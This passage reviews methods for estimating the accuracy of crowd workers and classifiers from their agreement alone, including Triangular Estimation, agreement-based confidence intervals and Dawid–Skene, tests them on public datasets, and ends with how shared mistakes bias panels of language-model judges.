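T₁ is large when few workers are informative, and halving *a* multiplies it by more than sixteen. The proof compares two crowds that are very hard to tell apart. In both, everyone except workers 1, 2 and 3 guesses. In the first crowd, worker 1 is always right and workers 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time. In the second, worker 1 is right 95% of the time and workers 2 and 3 are right 61.1% of the time. Worker 1 agrees with each of the other two on 60% of items in both crowds. Only the agreement between workers 2 and 3 differs, at 52.0% in the first crowd and 52.5% in the second. That gap would reach two standard errors only after about 45,000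 items.

T₂ is large when the average reliability is close to zero, because it is hard to tell who is mostly right and who is mostly wrong. Suppose two workers in a crowd of fifty are right 95% of the time and two are wrong 95% of the time. How often these four agree with each other shows that they form two opposed pairs, but only the other 46 workers can show which pair is right. If those workers are right 51% of the time, they help very little. Bonald and Combes place the boundary between easy and hard cases at a B of about √n, which for fifty workers means an average accuracy of 57%. Well above this level, a simple majority vote is usually right, so the signs are easy to find.

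A simulated crowd like this one labelled 10,000 items, with each worker labelling about a quarter of them. The largest error in any worker's estimated reliability averaged 0.06 for Triangular Estimation, or three percentage points of accuracy. It averaged 0.39, or 19 points, for a likelihood method that started from a spectral estimate and ran for ten rounds, probably because that method sometimes got the signs wrong. The likelihood method was slightly more accurate in the easier simulations.

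Triangular Estimation is "minimax optimal", meaning that the number of items it needs in the worst case matches the lower bound up to constants and a logarithmic term. The constants in the proofs are too loose for planning a job. For a 95% chance that all four accuracy estimates in the crew are within five percentage points of the truth, the lower bound is three items, while the guarantee for Triangular Estimation applies only from about 900 million. The standard errors in the table above suggest that about 1,200 would be enough.

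### Do the confidence intervals hold for real workers?

Standard errors assume that the model is right. Researchers can test how much this matters by computing confidence intervals from agreement and counting how often the intervals contain the workers' actual error rates. Joglekar and colleagues did this in 2013 with their sports photographs, image questions and student grades. They picked three workers at random, calculated an interval for each worker's error rate, and compared it with the share of items the worker got wrong. They repeated this 100 times for each confidence level from 5% to 95%.

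For the photographs and the image questions, the intervals contained the error rate at least as often as they should at every confidence level. For the grades, they contained it too rarely at confidence levels below 70%. With seven workers instead of three, they contained it often enough on all three datasets.

The test was fairly lenient, for three reasons. The 2013 method assumes that the errors in all three agreement rates push the estimate in the same direction, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. The "correct" answers to the image questions were the majority's answers, so any mistake that most workers shared counted as correct. And the researchers measured each worker's error rate on the same items they used for the estimate. Luck on those items moves both numbers together, so the gap between them is smaller than the gap between the estimate and the worker's long-run error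 rate. For worker 3 in the crew, the typical gap would be 1.2 points instead of 1.9.

The 2014 method uses the covariances to make the intervals up to 40% narrower, which also makes them more likely to miss a worker's true accuracy if the model is wrong. Joglekar and colleagues tested it on the sports photographs and on two other Mechanical Turk jobs. In one, 164 workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 800 pairs. In the other, 76 workers judged which of two events came first, for 462 pairs. The intervals were reasonably accurate overall but too narrow at high confidence levels, which a buyer would use before dismissing a worker.

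They traced part of the shortfall to pairs of workers who agreed only about half the time, which makes the three-worker formula unstable. Removing workers who disagreed with the majority on more than 40% of items improved the intervals considerably, especially at high confidence levels. This remedy is practical, but it uses the biased majority score to decide whom to remove.

Even an interval of 20 points either way is enough to separate a spammer from a worker who is right 95% of the time. The 2013 paper recommends dismissing a worker only if the whole interval for their error rate lies above the acceptable rate, so that an unlucky worker isn't mistaken for a bad one. In the paper's simulations of such caution, a buyer needed 450 items with 11 workers, 250 with 15, or 130 with 25 to be 90% confident that final answers were at least 90% accurate. The last combination needed the fewest labels,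 3,250.

### Agreement compared with the likelihood method

Joglekar and colleagues also compared their estimates with those from expectation-maximisation (Dawid and Skene's likelihood procedure) and from scoring each worker against the majority. They used the simulations described earlier, in which each worker had an error rate of 0.2 or 0.3. The table shows how far the estimated error rates were from the true ones on average.

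| Workers | Items | Agreement | Expectation-maximisation | Majority scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.0553 | 0.0552 | 0.0638 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.0345 | 0.0355 | 0.0626 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.0299 | 0.0309 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0360 | 0.0330 | 0.0344 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.0251 | 0.0235 | 0.0307 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.0224 | 0.0208 | 0.0303 |

With three workers, the agreement method and expectation-maximisation did about equally well, and with 400 items both did far better than majority scoring. With five workers, expectation-maximisation was slightly but consistently better. The agreement method loses some information by pooling the other four workers into two super-workers. With five workers and only 200 items, even majority scoring did better than the agreement method, because the bias in majority scoring was smaller than the noise in the agreement estimates.

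In simulations by Bonald and Combes, half of the workers were informative and half guessed. Even with only 50 items, as the number of workers grew, the agreement-based algorithm's average error in estimating accuracy approached that of an estimator that knew the correct labels. The estimation errors had little effect on the final labels. With ten workers and an average error rate of 31%, the algorithm made fewer than two more labelling mistakes over the whole run than a vote that used the true accuracies.

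These simulated workers all made their errors independently. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tested agreement-based estimates on real classification programs whose accuracy was known. They first searched a public collection for datasets on which the programs' errors might be close to independent. They let each program's accuracy differ between labels. The table shows the estimates for the more common label, with the true values in brackets.

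| Dataset | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 88.7% (88.4%) | 88.5% (88.0%) | 86.3% (86.4%) |
| Ring | 67.3% (70.9%) | 60.2% (70.3%) | 61.0% (70.8%) |
| Mushroom | 94.8% (81.4%) | 87.7% (79.8%) | 73.2% (78.2%) |

On twonorm, with 7,400 items, the errors are no larger than chance would produce. On ring, the estimates are four to ten points too low. On mushroom, which the paper counts as a failure, the method produced an impossible accuracy above 100%. The paper's summary describes the estimates as accurate to better than one part in a hundred, which is true only of twonorm. So the method worked well on one of three datasets, even though the researchers had chosen all three to suit it.

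### Six public datasets

Bonald and Combes tested both their algorithms on six public datasets with known answers. In Bird, workers identified birds in photographs, and in Dog they identified breeds. Duchenne asked whether smiles were genuine, and Web asked how relevant search results were. RTE and Temp are the two sentence-pair jobs from the interval tests. The table shows the share of final labels that were wrong. The first likelihood column, from the paper on the agreement-based algorithm, is for the standard Dawid–Skene method. The second, from the paper on Triangular Estimation, is for the version with a spectral starting point.

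| Dataset | Items | Workers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Agreement-based | Spectral start | Triangular Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 108 | 39 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Dog | 807 | 109 | 0.00 or 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Duchenne | 160 | 64 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Temp | 462 | 76 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
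| Web | 2,665 | 177 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The two papers merged the four breeds in the Dog dataset into two groups in different ways, which explains the two figures for the majority vote. The paper on Triangular Estimation also removed workers with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise none of the methods could consistently match a majority vote.

The agreement-based algorithm clearly beat the majority vote only on Web, where it made about 200 fewer mistakes. On Duchenne it made about three fewer. On Bird it was wrong on 23% of the photographs, compared with 10% for Dawid and Skene's method. Bonald and Combes mention the small number of photographs, but another cause may be that workers err more often on one label than the other, which only Dawid and Skene's model allows for.

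Triangular Estimation did well on Bird and Web but badly on RTE, where it got 38% of labels wrong compared with 10% for a majority vote. A likely cause is that RTE workers had few items in common. The average worker labelled 49 of the 800 items, so two workers would share about three if they chose items at random. The algorithm looks for the pair with the most extreme correlation, and two workers who share only one item always have a measured correlation of 1 or −1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average overlap on Web is just as small. Other methods also failed on RTE, including one of Dalvi and colleagues' spectral algorithms, which got 89% of the labels wrong. Reversing its answers would leave only 11% wrong, which suggests that it chose the mirror image of the correct solution.

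These figures are errors in the final labels, so they are weak evidence of how well each method estimated the workers' accuracy. Suppose all workers are right 80% of the time and a method rates them all at 94%. Every vote then gets about twice the weight it should, but the final labels stay the same. Bonald and Combes explain that they had no information about the workers' reliability, but they could have checked each worker's labels against the known answers, as Joglekar and colleagues did for RTE and Temp.

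### Panels of language models

A buyer can have every language model in a panel label every item, so any two models have plenty of items in common and sampling error is small. Shared mistakes then matter much more. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three strongest judges were right 71% of the time on the safety dataset, but the estimate based on their agreement was 91%. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around that estimate would run from about 90% to 92%. It would be about 20 points too high, because it allows for sampling error but not for shared mistakes.

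Measures of uncertainty based on disagreement have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes one, vote entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous, whether the judges are all right or all wrong. The paper also fits Dawid and Skene's model to the judges' yes/no verdicts without gold labels, and uses the majority vote to choose between the two mirror-image solutions.

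*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares the answers of a panel of eight language models with people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. Each model chose between two responses or called a tie. The panel's majority vote matched the human label on only about half of the test items, compared with a third expected from picking among the three answers at random. The paper warns that adding more judges does not necessarily add independent measurements. The result measures how well the panel predicts people's preferences, which are not correct answers in the strict sense.

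Asking one model the same question several times raises a similar problem, because the model may repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates error rates from such repeated answers. A simple binomial model, which treats the answers as independent, fails, so the paper uses a beta-binomial model, which allows them to be correlated. This version can work without gold labels if the model separates the two kinds of item clearly enough, but it is more sensitive to wrong assumptions than methods that use a random sample of gold labels.

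Having judges rate more items doesn't remove all the error caused by a wrong model. *AGORA* proves this for Dawid and Skene's method when judges rate quality on a scale. The method treats each rating level as a separate class. If quality varies continuously instead, the estimates settle on the class model that fits the ratings best, and part of the resulting error remains however many items the judges rate.

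Buyers who can afford some gold labels can use them to rank the judges by accuracy and keep only the best, or keep the whole panel and use the labels to correct its combined probabilities. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares the two approaches using a fixed number of labelled examples and finds that correcting the whole panel usually works better.
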